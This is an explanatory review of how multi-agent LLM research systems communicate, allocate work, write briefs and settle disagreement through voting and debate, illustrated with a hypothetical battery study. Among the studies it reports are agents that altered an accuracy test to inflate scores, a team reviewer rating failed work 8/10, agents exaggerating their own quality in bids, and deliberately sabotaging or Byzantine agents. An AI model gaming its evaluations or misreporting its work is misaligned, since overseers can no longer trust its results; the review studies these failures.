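NLIP passed messages about eight times as fast as the official A2A package, but it finished the whole task only 10% faster because the language model took up most of the time. Nearly all the difference in message speed came from opening connections. When the A2A software reused its connections, NLIP was 2.75 times as fast on one machine and only slightly faster on a second, more powerful machine. A second A2A package ran about twice as fast as the official one, so part of the delay came from the official package's code rather than the protocol. The tests ran one request at a time, so they don't show how the protocols compare under heavy load.

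Saving 58 milliseconds per message is irrelevant in a battery test that takes months. Neither study measured whether the receiving agent kept the right unit, sample or degree of certainty, which matters much more in research than speed.

### Different readings of a shared goal

Agents can exchange valid messages and still pursue different goals, a problem Acharya (2026) calls semantic intent divergence. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) summarises Acharya's finding that agents cooperating without a shared model of the process interpret the shared objective inconsistently.

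In the battery study, every agent might accept the goal of finding out whether the salt lengthens battery life. The experiment agent takes "life" to mean the number of charging cycles before capacity falls to 80%, but the search agent takes it to mean years in storage and collects papers about that. Both report their evidence in the correct format, and the writing agent combines it, although the salt could improve one kind of life and worsen the other.

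Nechepurenko and Shuvalov add that meaning can drift over several rounds of messages without an obvious error at any step. "Cycles to 80% capacity" might become "cycle life", then "lifetime", then "durability". A reader of the last message could not recover the original definition.

A protocol can reduce this risk by making agents refer to a written definition instead of restating the goal. For example, every result could include the identifier of an agreed measure, such as "cycles to 80% capacity at 45 °C". A program could then combine only results with the same identifier. The agents still have to agree on the measure before work begins, which is one purpose of a work contract.

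### Free text, typed messages and internal states

Agents can exchange information in free text, in structured messages with fixed fields, or by passing on part of a model's internal state. As a language model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers that it uses to produce its next words. In principle, a second model can take in some of these numbers directly, so the first doesn't have to write everything out for the second to read. The two models must be compatible, or a trained converter must translate between them.

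| | Free text | Typed message | Internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Anything the agent can put into words | Only what the fields allow | Potentially also information that the model has not put into words |
| What a simple program can check | Very little | Missing fields, types, allowed units and limits | Whether the data has the right size and form, but not what it means |
| Whether a person can read it | Yes | Yes, with a description of the fields | No |

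Typed messages are best for information the team already knows it will need. *Networked Intelligence* (2026) argues that agents, instruments and researchers should write typed entries with their provenance into a shared record, so that a planning agent can look up a hypothesis and its history without reconstructing them from free text. Sun and colleagues' experiments on blockers also support using fixed fields for important restrictions.

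Fixed fields work less well for discoveries. If battery cells fail early because they rested too long before their first charge, a report with no field for resting time will leave out the cause. An agent writing free text could mention it. Fields can also mean different things to different groups, and *Networked Intelligence* warns of translation problems when scientists in different disciplines share a record.

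LAP combines free text with typed messages. An agent can describe a measurement in ordinary language, such as an X-ray scan "from 10 to 80 degrees". The instrument's agent replies with a proposed command that has a number and unit for every setting, along with a list of any values it had to assume. The first agent must confirm the command before it runs, and the software checks it against the instrument's limits. Free text therefore never controls the instrument directly, and the list of assumptions exposes some misunderstandings before the measurement uses up a sample.

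Exchanging internal states is hardest to justify where mistakes have serious consequences. If the search agent passed on its internal state and the experiment agent then tested at the wrong temperature, a researcher could not read the exchange to find out whether the search agent had left out the correct temperature or the experiment agent had ignored it. The team would also need a readable record, and someone would have to check that it matched what the agents exchanged.

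The safest message about batch 8 would include a typed concentration with its unit, sample, margin of error and measurement status. It would also include a free-text note for anything unusual and a link to the weighing log, so that the experiment agent could recalculate the concentration from the log before using it.

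## Deciding which agent does what

A clear message helps only if it reaches an agent that can act on it. Suppose the writing agent in the battery study finds, while drafting the report, that the cells with the salt ran at 45 °C but the cells without it ran only at 25 °C. Any difference between them could come from the temperature, so the study needs a control experiment with salt-free cells at 45 °C. What happens next depends on how the team allocates work.

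| Method | Who decides | Information behind the decision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | The designer, before the run | What the designer expected to happen | An unexpected problem has nowhere to go |
| Orchestrator | One agent or program, during the run | Its own record and the other agents' reports | A poor report or a poor brief leads to the wrong work |
| Bidding | Agents make offers and a manager picks one | Each agent's description of its own abilities | No agent bids, or an overconfident one wins |
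| Runtime selection | The agent that has just finished | Saved artifacts, open problems, history and remaining budget | Agents keep discussing a problem without fixing it |

Real systems mix these methods. In AutoScientists, for example, the agents act in a fixed rotation but choose their own experiments.

### Fixed pipelines and orchestrators

A fixed pipeline sets the order of the agents in advance, perhaps with a few branches and loops. Liu and colleagues argue in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* that this suits research badly because the right next step depends on what has just gone wrong. For example, a missing result needs an experiment, while a broken bibliography needs only a simple check. The designer can include a step for every possible problem, which uses a lot of resources, or leave some steps out and hope the problems they address don't occur.

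An orchestrator can change the plan as results come in. In *Colombo* (2026), a research system for optimisation problems, the orchestrator tracks the target, the candidate approaches, the results so far and the unresolved obligations. A proved claim may allow the next step of an argument, a refuted conjecture may end an approach, and an inconclusive experiment may require a sharper test.

The orchestrator can respond only to what the other agents report. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) divides a report into the state of the work, a request for a change, and the evidence for both. Removing any of these parts lowered success on GAIA2, a general benchmark, and removing the evidence lowered it most, though each result averages only two runs. In the battery study, an agent reports that a control is missing, requests a run of salt-free cells at 45 °C, and gives the list of test temperatures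 as evidence.

### Bidding for work

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed that agents negotiate over tasks much as contractors do:

1. A manager announces a task. The announcement gives a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
2. Each agent checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against others on offer.
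3. An idle agent bids on the task it prefers and describes its relevant abilities.
4. The manager awards the contract to the most suitable bidder. The winner can split the task and become a manager itself.

Managers and the agents that take on their tasks choose each other, and each side uses information that the other may lack. In Smith's simulation of a sensor network that mapped road traffic, managers chose sensors spread across their area, while sensors chose a nearby manager, and neither side had to know the other's criteria.

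A task may attract no bids because every suitable agent is busy, because the idle agents prefer other work, or because no agent is eligible. Smith let managers demand to know immediately which case applies, since waiting helps in the first two but not in the third. An agent with several bids outstanding can win more work than it can start. Smith thought the protocol worked best for tasks that divide into fairly independent parts. The battery team has only one experiment agent, so an auction for the control experiment would be pointless unless outside laboratories could bid.

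Language-model agents can bid by estimating their own chance of success. *Agora* (2026), an auction system unrelated to the communication protocol of the same name, calibrates these estimates by adjusting them to match how often each agent succeeds. It then weighs them against the agent's price and speed. Each task needs one extra query per eligible agent, so 20 tasks with five eligible agents each would need 100 extra queries.

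Choosing agents by their bids without such a correction can be worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which greatly exaggerated their quality. A manager that trusted the agents' own scores always chose one of the three, and the work averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing at random gave 0.68. Choosing by true quality gave 0.95, the most verification could achieve, because the simulated manager knew the true values.

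Choosing agents by their own scores did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 variations, mainly when at least 30% of the agents exaggerated substantially. A test with real Claude models had a similar result, but it included only ten tasks. Choosing by claimed quality gave 8.90 out of 10, while random choice and verified scores both gave 9.30. An overconfident agent would cause the same problem as a lying one, since it would submit the same bid.

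### Letting agents choose the next agent

Liu and colleagues call their version of runtime selection Runtime Agent Coordination. They tested it by changing only the coordination in Agent Laboratory, EvoScientist and ARK. The tasks came from published papers in six fields, including neuroscience, energy and physics. Each system received a research question, related papers and raw data, but not the paper the task came from. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran the agents, and GPT-5.5 marked the results out of 100.

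The researchers compared four conditions, each adding to the one before. They started with the original workflow, then let agents exchange messages, then let the current agent choose its successor, and finally added work contracts and verification. A contract stated the objective, the files the agent could read or change, and the required output. A verifier compared the saved files with the contract and sent its verdict to the next agent, but could not block work.

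| Condition | Agent Laboratory (10 tasks) | EvoScientist (10 tasks) | ARK (5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original workflow | 5.47 | 15.99 | 16.66 |
| Messages added | 9.63 | 12.07 | 17.40 |
| Agents choose the next agent | 12.08 | 18.53 | 18.42 |
| Contracts and verification added | 9.88 | 15.96 | 17.98 |

Runtime selection had the highest mean in all three systems, but the scores were poor. No mean reached 19, and the best single result in the experiment was 43.1. Each system attempted each task once per condition, with a single random seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much the scores would vary between attempts.

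The scores also varied widely between tasks. With runtime selection, Agent Laboratory's score rose from 0 to 24.6 on a physics task about estimating the accuracy of quantum circuits, then fell to 4.3 when the researchers added contracts and verification. EvoScientist scored 39.2, 10.4, 43.1 and 16.5 on the same task under the four conditions. Without this task, the drop from adding contracts and verification shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.2 in Agent Laboratory and disappears in EvoScientist. The table is therefore weak evidence that contracts and verification do harm.

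The case for runtime selection is somewhat stronger. It still beat the original workflow in every system when the physics task was excluded, and it did better in 17 of the 25 system-task pairings. If each pairing were equally likely to go either way, runtime selection would win at least 17 about 5% of the time. However, the systems shared tasks, so the pairings are not fully independent, as that calculation assumes.

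With runtime selection, the estimated cost per task fell from $7.09 to $4.33 in Agent Laboratory and from $69 to $64 in ARK, but rose from $15 to $50 in EvoScientist. EvoScientist's higher score may therefore come partly from extra computing.

On five tasks from another benchmark, DiscoveryBench, contracts and verification produced the largest mean gain over the original workflow, 25.9 points, compared with 18.1 for runtime selection alone. The effect again varied widely. On one task, the full set of additions raised Agent Laboratory's score from 0 to 100 and lowered EvoScientist's from 12.5 to 0. The researchers did not choose the tasks by any fixed rule, so the results may not represent the benchmark.

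### The missing control under two methods

The missing control in the battery study shows where a fixed pipeline and runtime selection part ways.

| Step | Fixed pipeline | Runtime selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The writing agent notices that no salt-free cells ran at 45 °C | The writing agent notices the same gap |
| 2 | Writing is the last stage, so the agent cannot request an experiment | The agent records the gap as an open problem and checks the remaining budget |
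| 3 | The agent mentions the gap, weakens the conclusion or ignores the problem | The agent chooses the experiment agent and asks for the control |
| 4 | The team delivers the report without the control | The experiment agent runs the cells and chooses the analysis agent |
| 5 | No further work takes place | The analysis agent compares cells at the same temperature, and the writing agent revises the report |

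If a designer added a single loop from writing back to planning and used it for every problem, even a mislabelled figure would go through planning, testing and analysis again.

One of ARK's runs contained a similar repair. While designing a cancer vaccine, the team produced a graph that showed the baseline instead of its proposed method, and a reviewing agent spotted the error. ARK's original workflow would have sent the finding to the planner, but runtime selection sent it straight to the writer, which changed the analysis code and redrew the graph with both methods. The run scored 14.1, compared with 9.8 for the original workflow, though the repair may not explain the difference. The team kept revising until it reached its limit of 46 turns, but its main experiments still used one simulated tumour instead of the seven patients the task required.

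Runtime selection can also stall. In EvoScientist's lowest-scoring run with selection on the physics task, a reviewer found that the report gave a standard error of 0.011 where the data gave 0.015. The planner identified a likely cause and proposed changes to the code, but the team spent its six remaining turns on planning and never changed the code. The writing agent in the battery study could also keep choosing a planner, or choose itself and only soften the wording. Even the right choice would come late, because running the missing control may take months. Whichever method the team uses, planning the controls before the first test is better than discovering during writing that one is missing.

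### What a good brief contains

Choosing the right agent is not enough if its instructions are poor. A brief is the set of instructions that an agent receives with a task, and a work contract is a brief with terms that someone can check afterwards. The experiment agent might receive this one:

| Part of the brief | Example for the missing control |
|---|---|
| Objective | Measure how fast salt-free cells lose capacity at 45 °C, to separate the effect of the salt from that of the temperature |
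| Inputs | The test plan and charging script from the cells with the salt |
| Limits | Use 12 cells, and change nothing except the electrolyte |
| Required output | The capacity of every cell after every cycle, with a log of any departures from the plan |
| Stopping condition | Stop after 500 cycles, or stop and report if the temperature leaves the range of 44 to 46 °C |
| What the recipient cannot know | The cells with the salt rested for 12 hours before their first charge, which only the preparation log records |

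The last part is the easiest to forget, because whoever writes the brief has to notice which facts are missing from another agent's context. Without it, the experiment agent could follow every other instruction and still run a control with a different resting time.

Prakash adds a deadline, a token limit and a rule for failures. Suppose an agent with a limit of 6,000 tokens uses 8,200. Under a strict rule, the software rejects the result but keeps it for inspection. Under a lenient one, it accepts the result and records the violation. Software can easily check a token limit or a deadline, but Prakash leaves the criteria for success in free text, so judging whether a result meets them takes more than a simple program.

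Checkable contract terms do catch some failures. In one EvoScientist run, a coding agent replied that its folders were empty and that it was starting from scratch, then stopped. The reply counted as output, but the contract also required new files, so the verifier recorded a failure. The next agent wrote the missing code, but it was already due to act, so the verdict may have made no difference.

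A team can also satisfy every contract and still miss its goal. In another run, EvoScientist planned a six-stage system for proving geometry theorems. The coding agent built only the first stage, which read the problems and made simple deductions. That stage passed its 89 tests, so the verifier approved it. Other agents then fixed bugs, drew 11 figures and wrote an 861-line report. The system solved none of the 30 test problems, yet all seven checks passed and the team's own reviewer gave the work 8 out of 10. The external score was 9.7, compared with 16.3 for the original workflow. A better contract for the coding stage would have listed the five unfinished stages and forbidden the final report until the team had built them or explicitly dropped them.

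### Whether orchestrators give each agent what it needs

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write briefs for a whole team of agents. Each of the 110 scenarios describes two to six roles and gives the model 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give each role exactly the pieces it needs. In one version of the test it lists the pieces by number, and in the other it writes the instructions. One piece in each scenario is a distraction, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the model write the briefs but is useless to the agents that receive them.

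The 33 models got every role right 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7%. Claude Fable 5 scored 31.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.9%. Stronger models have appeared since.

These figures understate the quality of the briefs, because one misplaced piece fails a whole scenario. When Opus 4.8 listed pieces by number, it included 95% of the pieces the roles needed, and 94% of the pieces it included belonged there, but it got every role right in only 18% of scenarios.

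Models more often gave agents too much information than too little. When listing pieces of information by number, they averaged 2.2 unnecessary inclusions per scenario, while GPT-5.5 averaged about one every two scenarios. They also left out needed facts, particularly background that several roles shared, which they omitted 12% to 45% of the time depending on the role and the type of team. Some models put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the agent would see it only after opening the file.

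Omissions are probably the greater danger in research. Sun and colleagues count any unneeded fact as an error, but researchers often cannot tell in advance which facts will matter, and an extra sentence about resting times could save an experiment. But some information has to stay hidden. In software, a coding agent that sees the private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem. Likewise, an analysis agent that decides which faulty cells to exclude should not know which cells contain the salt.

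The benchmark scores only the briefs and doesn't run the agents that would receive them, so it doesn't show how many of these errors would have spoiled the work. Having the model first list what each agent needs, then write the briefs, did not raise the pass rate for any of the three smaller models tested this way.

### Parallel agents and rubrics in The Agentic Scientist

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Sakana AI that combines several of these methods. A controller runs parallel workers, which take research turns from a shared queue. In each turn, an ideation agent studies earlier results and writes a contract containing a testable hypothesis, an ordered plan and rubrics, which are criteria the work must meet. This agent is not allowed to run experiments, and software rejects a contract with missing fields. An execution agent then writes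 and tests the code. The workers share their conclusions after each turn.

The system counts a contract as complete when the work meets every rubric, but it replaces the worker's best program only if the new program is also correct and scores higher. An idea that fails can therefore count as finished work, which gives the agents less reason to present it as a success.

After the search, other agents plan baselines and ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to see what it contributes. Planning these before writing begins could prevent some missing controls. During writing, however, failed checks go back to the writing agent, which can narrow a claim but cannot get a new experiment run. If every agent had overlooked a control, it would therefore stay missing, as it would in any other fixed pipeline.

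Lange and colleagues tested parts of the system on a task in which agents improved the training of a small model for mathematics. They ran each setup three times.

| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| One, two or four workers | Two workers matched the best score of one in less than half the time; four brought no further improvement |
| Shared or separate knowledge | Sharing sped up the search and narrowed the gap between workers, but final best scores did not differ significantly |
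| The model and its coding software | Kimi K3 scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at a quarter of the cost; GPT-5.6 Sol improved less |

The paper concludes that reliable research depends on orchestration as well as on the model. These ablations support only the narrower claim that orchestration made the search faster. They didn't vary the rubrics or contracts, so they don't show whether those made the results more reliable. In a separate comparison of 70 runs on five tasks, the choice of model mattered more than the coding software around it.

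No rubric covered one serious problem. In two of the three runs with Kimi K3, the agents changed how the system measured accuracy, for example by letting the trained model vote among several answers instead of giving one. Scores rose although the training had not improved. The instructions asked for a better training method but never said to leave the test alone, and the researchers found the change only when they inspected the programs by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake, following the instructions so literally that it never adjusted the training settings after changing the method. A brief for this task should therefore have said that the agents could change the training settings but not the test.

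## Debate, agreement and dissent

Agents with a good brief may still reach different conclusions. Suppose three agents analyse the battery data, and two conclude that the salt does not help while the third concludes that it does. The team can take a vote, or it can have the agents read each other's reasoning and revise their answers, which researchers call debate. Many systems debate first and vote at the end.

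Either method can produce agreement, but the agents may agree on a wrong answer. Their agreement is good evidence that the answer is correct only if they were unlikely to make the same mistake.

### What a vote can correct

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three agents are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

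If three agents are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they share every error, they always vote the same way, and the vote is right only 80% of the time. Errors that agents make together because they share a model, a source or an assumption are called correlated errors.

Real teams probably fall between these extremes. The middle column below assumes that something misleads every agent on 10% of questions and that their other errors are independent. Each agent is still right on 80% of questions overall.

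| Number of agents voting | Independent errors | Some shared errors | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
| Very many | Almost 100% | Almost 90% | 80% |

Unanimous agreement is also less informative when agents share errors. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. If they share every error, they always agree and are right 80% of the time. Someone who saw only the three matching answers could not tell which case applied. In the battery study, every agent that included the cells from contaminated batch 7 would conclude that the salt does not help, so adding more such agents would only add wrong votes.

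A majority vote can lower accuracy. If each of three independent agents is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

### Whether discussion adds anything

Five agents did better by voting on their first answers than by debating, as described earlier. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. It models an agent's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the agent adds one to an answer's count each time it receives that answer.

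For example, an agent with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one has a 60% belief in the right answer. It then hears from another agent with the same belief. There is a 60% chance that it hears the right answer, which raises its belief to 4/6, and a 40% chance that it hears the wrong one, which lowers its belief to 3/6. On average, its belief does not change:

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

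Debate may help or harm a particular agent, but on average it does not move agents towards the truth. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, agents' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round.

Discussion can make the final vote worse, because agents that copy each other no longer make independent mistakes. On simple arithmetic, a vote among five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 99% of the time before any debate, but only 67% of the time after three rounds. A single agent was right 81% of the time.

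The main weakness of the theory is that its agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Debate could do better if agents recognised a good argument or found new evidence. Choi and colleagues saw a possible sign of this on medical questions, where Qwen agents playing roles such as doctor and psychologist scored 84.2% with the best debate and 82.4% with voting. The difference is small, and Llama 3.1 8B did better with voting than with debate on the same kind of question.

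*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence for discussion. Its teams each had four different models, ranging from older ones such as GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The teams answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion, then vote | Best single model | At least one agent right |
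|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79% |

Discussion beat voting on all five benchmarks, probably because a vote gives weak models as much influence as strong ones. But the best single model did slightly better than discussion on four benchmarks and much better on mathematics. Discussion also used more computing than voting, and the researchers did not test the best model answering repeatedly with the same amount of computing as discussion.

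These results are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues. Discussion helps little when the agents are copies of one model with the same information, but it can help when some agents have more knowledge than others. Even then, using the strongest model alone may work better.

### How Co-Scientist uses debate

A simple vote is impractical when agents propose hypotheses, because they rarely propose exactly the same one. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, in which hypotheses compete in pairs instead. All of the system's agents used Gemini 2.0 in the study.

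1. **Planning.** A scientist states a research goal. The system turns it into criteria such as novelty and testability, and a supervisor agent assigns the work.
2. **Generation.** An agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts.
3. **Review.** A second agent quickly rejects obviously flawed hypotheses. It checks the rest against published work and breaks some of them into assumptions that it tests separately.
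4. **Tournament.** A ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs. It simulates a debate of several turns for the strongest ones and makes a shorter comparison for the others. Another agent groups similar hypotheses so that they are more likely to meet.
5. **Evolution.** An agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. The new versions do not replace the old ones and have to compete against them.
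6. **Meta-review.** An agent looks for problems that recur in the reviews and debates, and the system adds its findings to the other agents' instructions.

The supervisor uses statistics from the tournament to decide what to run next and when to stop. The scientist can add reviews or hypotheses during the process, and at the end chooses which candidates to test.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which were developed for chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200 and gains or loses points after every match. Under the standard formula, the expected chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is:

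1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time, and an unexpected win earns more points than an expected one. The rating measures how often Gemini picks a hypothesis over others, not whether the hypothesis is true. If Gemini undervalues a certain kind of explanation, that bias can affect every match.

Co-Scientist's ratings of its hypotheses rose with computing time across 203 research goals, which suggests that later hypotheses were better by the system's own standards. Human experts provided a more independent test on 11 goals. They narrowly preferred Co-Scientist to three single models, giving it an average rank of 2.36 out of four, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

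### What the laboratory results support

Gottweis and colleagues also report laboratory work in three areas. In the leukaemia and liver studies, experts chose which of the system's highly ranked candidates to test.

| Problem | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | Five drugs from the top 30 | Three reduced the viability of leukaemia cells |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | Three drugs | One, KIRA6, inhibited several cell lines |
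| Liver fibrosis | Three biological targets | Drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in miniature lab-grown livers |
| Spread of antibiotic resistance | The top-ranked mechanism | It matched a discovery that researchers had made but not yet published |

These results show that Co-Scientist can propose hypotheses that pass an early experimental test, but they are far from showing that the treatments work. KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against one leukaemia cell line as against a non-cancerous one, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the non-cancerous cells. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that drugs proposed by Co-Scientist and by Robin, a similar system from FutureHouse, still need preclinical and clinical tests.

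The laboratory results also do not show how much debate contributed. Measuring this would require testing candidates from the same system without debate, chosen in the same way. In a separate test that covered only ranking, Gottweis and colleagues found that a debate prompt ranked good hypotheses more accurately than a simple comparison prompt and made the ranking less dependent on which hypothesis came first.

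Other parts of the system may matter more than debate. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), most of the computing goes into verifying hypotheses. When the reviewing agent rated ideas that were already published, their average novelty score was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. These ideas should have scored low, so searching corrected an error that the agent could easily have repeated in a debate.

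The Virtual Lab, which Swanson and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, organises discussion as meetings led by an agent playing the principal investigator. Agents with fixed scientific roles contribute, and a critic looks for mistakes. The leader then summarises the discussion and decides what to do next. An objection can be lost if the leader leaves it out of the summary, whereas Co-Scientist keeps competing hypotheses in its tournament. The agents are also less independent than their roles suggest because, as Pappu and colleagues note, they are copies of one model. Laboratory tests of the Virtual Lab's designs for proteins that bind to the COVID-19 virus likewise evaluated the whole system, not its meetings.

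### How discussions go wrong

Pitre, Hou and colleagues catalogued failed debates in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight sets of questions and programming problems, mostly with open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and GPT-OSS. In most of the debates, agents first answered alone, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The researchers analysed 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer.

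Recovery failures, in which agents had a chance to correct an error but did not, appeared in 94.9% of these debates. Consensus failures, such as agreeing before checking the evidence, appeared in 83.4%. The high rate of recovery failures is partly expected, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered from its mistakes.

Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but agents kept a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Some of this gap may come from the labelling, because the model that labelled the failed debates was told to explain a failure, while the one that labelled the successful debates did not know the outcome.

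Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers, and often persisted in later rounds. Agents also became more confident when they were wrong, so their stated confidence is a poor guide to which agent the team should trust.

Even so, discussion corrected more answers than it spoiled. The table covers six question sets and excludes programming.

| First-round majority | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
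|---|---|---|
| Right | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| Wrong | 20.7% | 40.6% |

The final answer was right in 55.8% of debates, while the first-round majority was right in 38.7%. The case for debate is therefore stronger than the failure counts suggest. The gain was largest on medical questions, where agents could search textbooks, so some of it may have come from new evidence rather than argument. On ethical questions, discussion changed 12.3% of answers from right to wrong and corrected only 3.3%.

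Access to evidence had the largest effect of any design choice. On questions that require several linked facts, retrieving relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Documents would probably help a single agent too, so this result is weak evidence about debate itself. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority. Assigning roles had no detectable effect.

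These debates were about questions with known answers, and most of the models were small or already dated. A research team may argue over months of files and experiments. Errors could then be easier to correct because there is more evidence, or harder to correct because later work depends on them.

### Losing the expert's answer

A correct minority does not always prevail, even when the other agents know that it has better information. Pappu and colleagues asked teams of four agents to imagine a crash on the Moon and rank 15 items by their value for survival. One agent received the reasoning behind NASA's expert ranking. The team then discussed the problem for four rounds.

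The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert agent's ranking. Telling the other agents who the expert was made no clear difference (82%). In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was not very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

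Teams that compromised more did worse, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. These are correlations, so they do not prove that compromise caused the errors. Larger teams also fell further behind their expert. This experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024.

The paper's headline result, that teams fell up to 41.1% short of their experts, comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where discussion scored 28% and at least one agent was right on 47.5% of questions. The "expert" changes from question to question, so no real team could always know whom to follow. The team scored only one percentage point below the best single model. When the researchers told the team which agent was strongest on each question, its score rose to 36%, so these newer models did make some use of expertise.

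One advantage of compromise is that it may protect a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the result barely changed. The other agents may have diluted the saboteur's views just as they diluted the expert's.

### Agreement with faulty agents

Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if it may behave in any way, including sending misleading messages. A classic theorem shows that, when every agent can contact every other, the honest agents can be sure of agreeing only if there are at least 3B + 1 agents in total, where B is the number of Byzantine agents. Four agents can tolerate one Byzantine agent, and ten can tolerate three.

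The theorem guarantees that a method exists, but language models may not follow it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer any number, but they had to choose one that an honest agent had proposed at the start.

Only 41.6% of groups succeeded when every agent was honest. Groups using the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Mentioning that malicious agents might exist lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added faulty agents, the groups rarely settled on a wrong value. They mostly ran out of time, a failure that would at least be visible in research.

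A simple rule outside the model can help agents agree despite sabotage. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave 15 honest agents a similar task and added saboteurs that pushed towards high or low numbers. Before each agent saw the proposals, a program filtered out as many of the highest and lowest values as there were saboteurs. With two saboteurs, groups agreed in one of ten trials without the filter and in all ten with it. The filter also worked when the researchers overestimated the number of saboteurs.

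The agents used a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and a saboteur that proposed moderate numbers might have evaded the filter. The filter also does not distinguish a saboteur from a correct dissenter, which is a greater concern for research. Suppose five analysis agents estimate the salt's effect on battery capacity as −1, −1, −1, 0 and 8 percentage points, and the last agent is right because it alone excluded the contaminated cells. The filter removes the highest and lowest values, so it discards the correct answer and leaves the team in close agreement on a false result.

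Numerical answers are easier to filter than written ones. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes a method for written answers, in which each agent rates its neighbours' messages and discards those it rates as unreliable before revising its own answer. An agent that makes the same mistake as the rest of the group could still reject the one correct message.

### Making better use of disagreement

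The simplest precaution is to save every agent's answer before any discussion. The results from Choi and colleagues support this, because a vote on first answers usually did at least as well as debate. But an independent first round is not enough by itself, since agents in the studies by Pitre and Pappu also started with their own answers and still lost correct ones later. Saved answers let the team see which agents changed position and ask why.

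Using different models can reduce correlated errors. In Pappu and colleagues' benchmarks, at least one agent was often right when the best single model was wrong, so a mixed team has useful knowledge that the best model lacks, but it still needs a way to recognise the right answer. Pitre and colleagues did not compare mixed teams with teams of identical models on the same questions, so their results cannot show which kind fails less. Different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same flawed paper or use the same contaminated data.

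Recording minority views is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, a minority with the correct answer changed the group's answer in 5.8% of cases and failed to change it in 13.5%. A record would keep the minority's answers available, but the researchers did not test whether this would lead to more correct results. Experiments on hidden profiles offer some support, since agents did much better when they had to give a reason against the leading option.

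Protecting the majority has the opposite risk, because the majority can be wrong. Choi and colleagues tested a rule that made agents keep any answer matching the majority. It raised the average score of two-round debates from 73.3% to 76.3%, just below the 76.9% for a simple vote. In an idealised version, agents that reached the right answer could never abandon it, and the score after five rounds was 82.9%. That version requires knowing in advance which answers are right, so a real team would need an external test to get close to this result.

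Agents should therefore have to present evidence before they change an answer. A valid reason might be a new document, a failed calculation or a specific error in the earlier argument, but not the number of agents who disagree. Retrieval helped both Pitre's debates and Co-Scientist's reviews, which supports giving agents more evidence, though neither study tested this exact rule.

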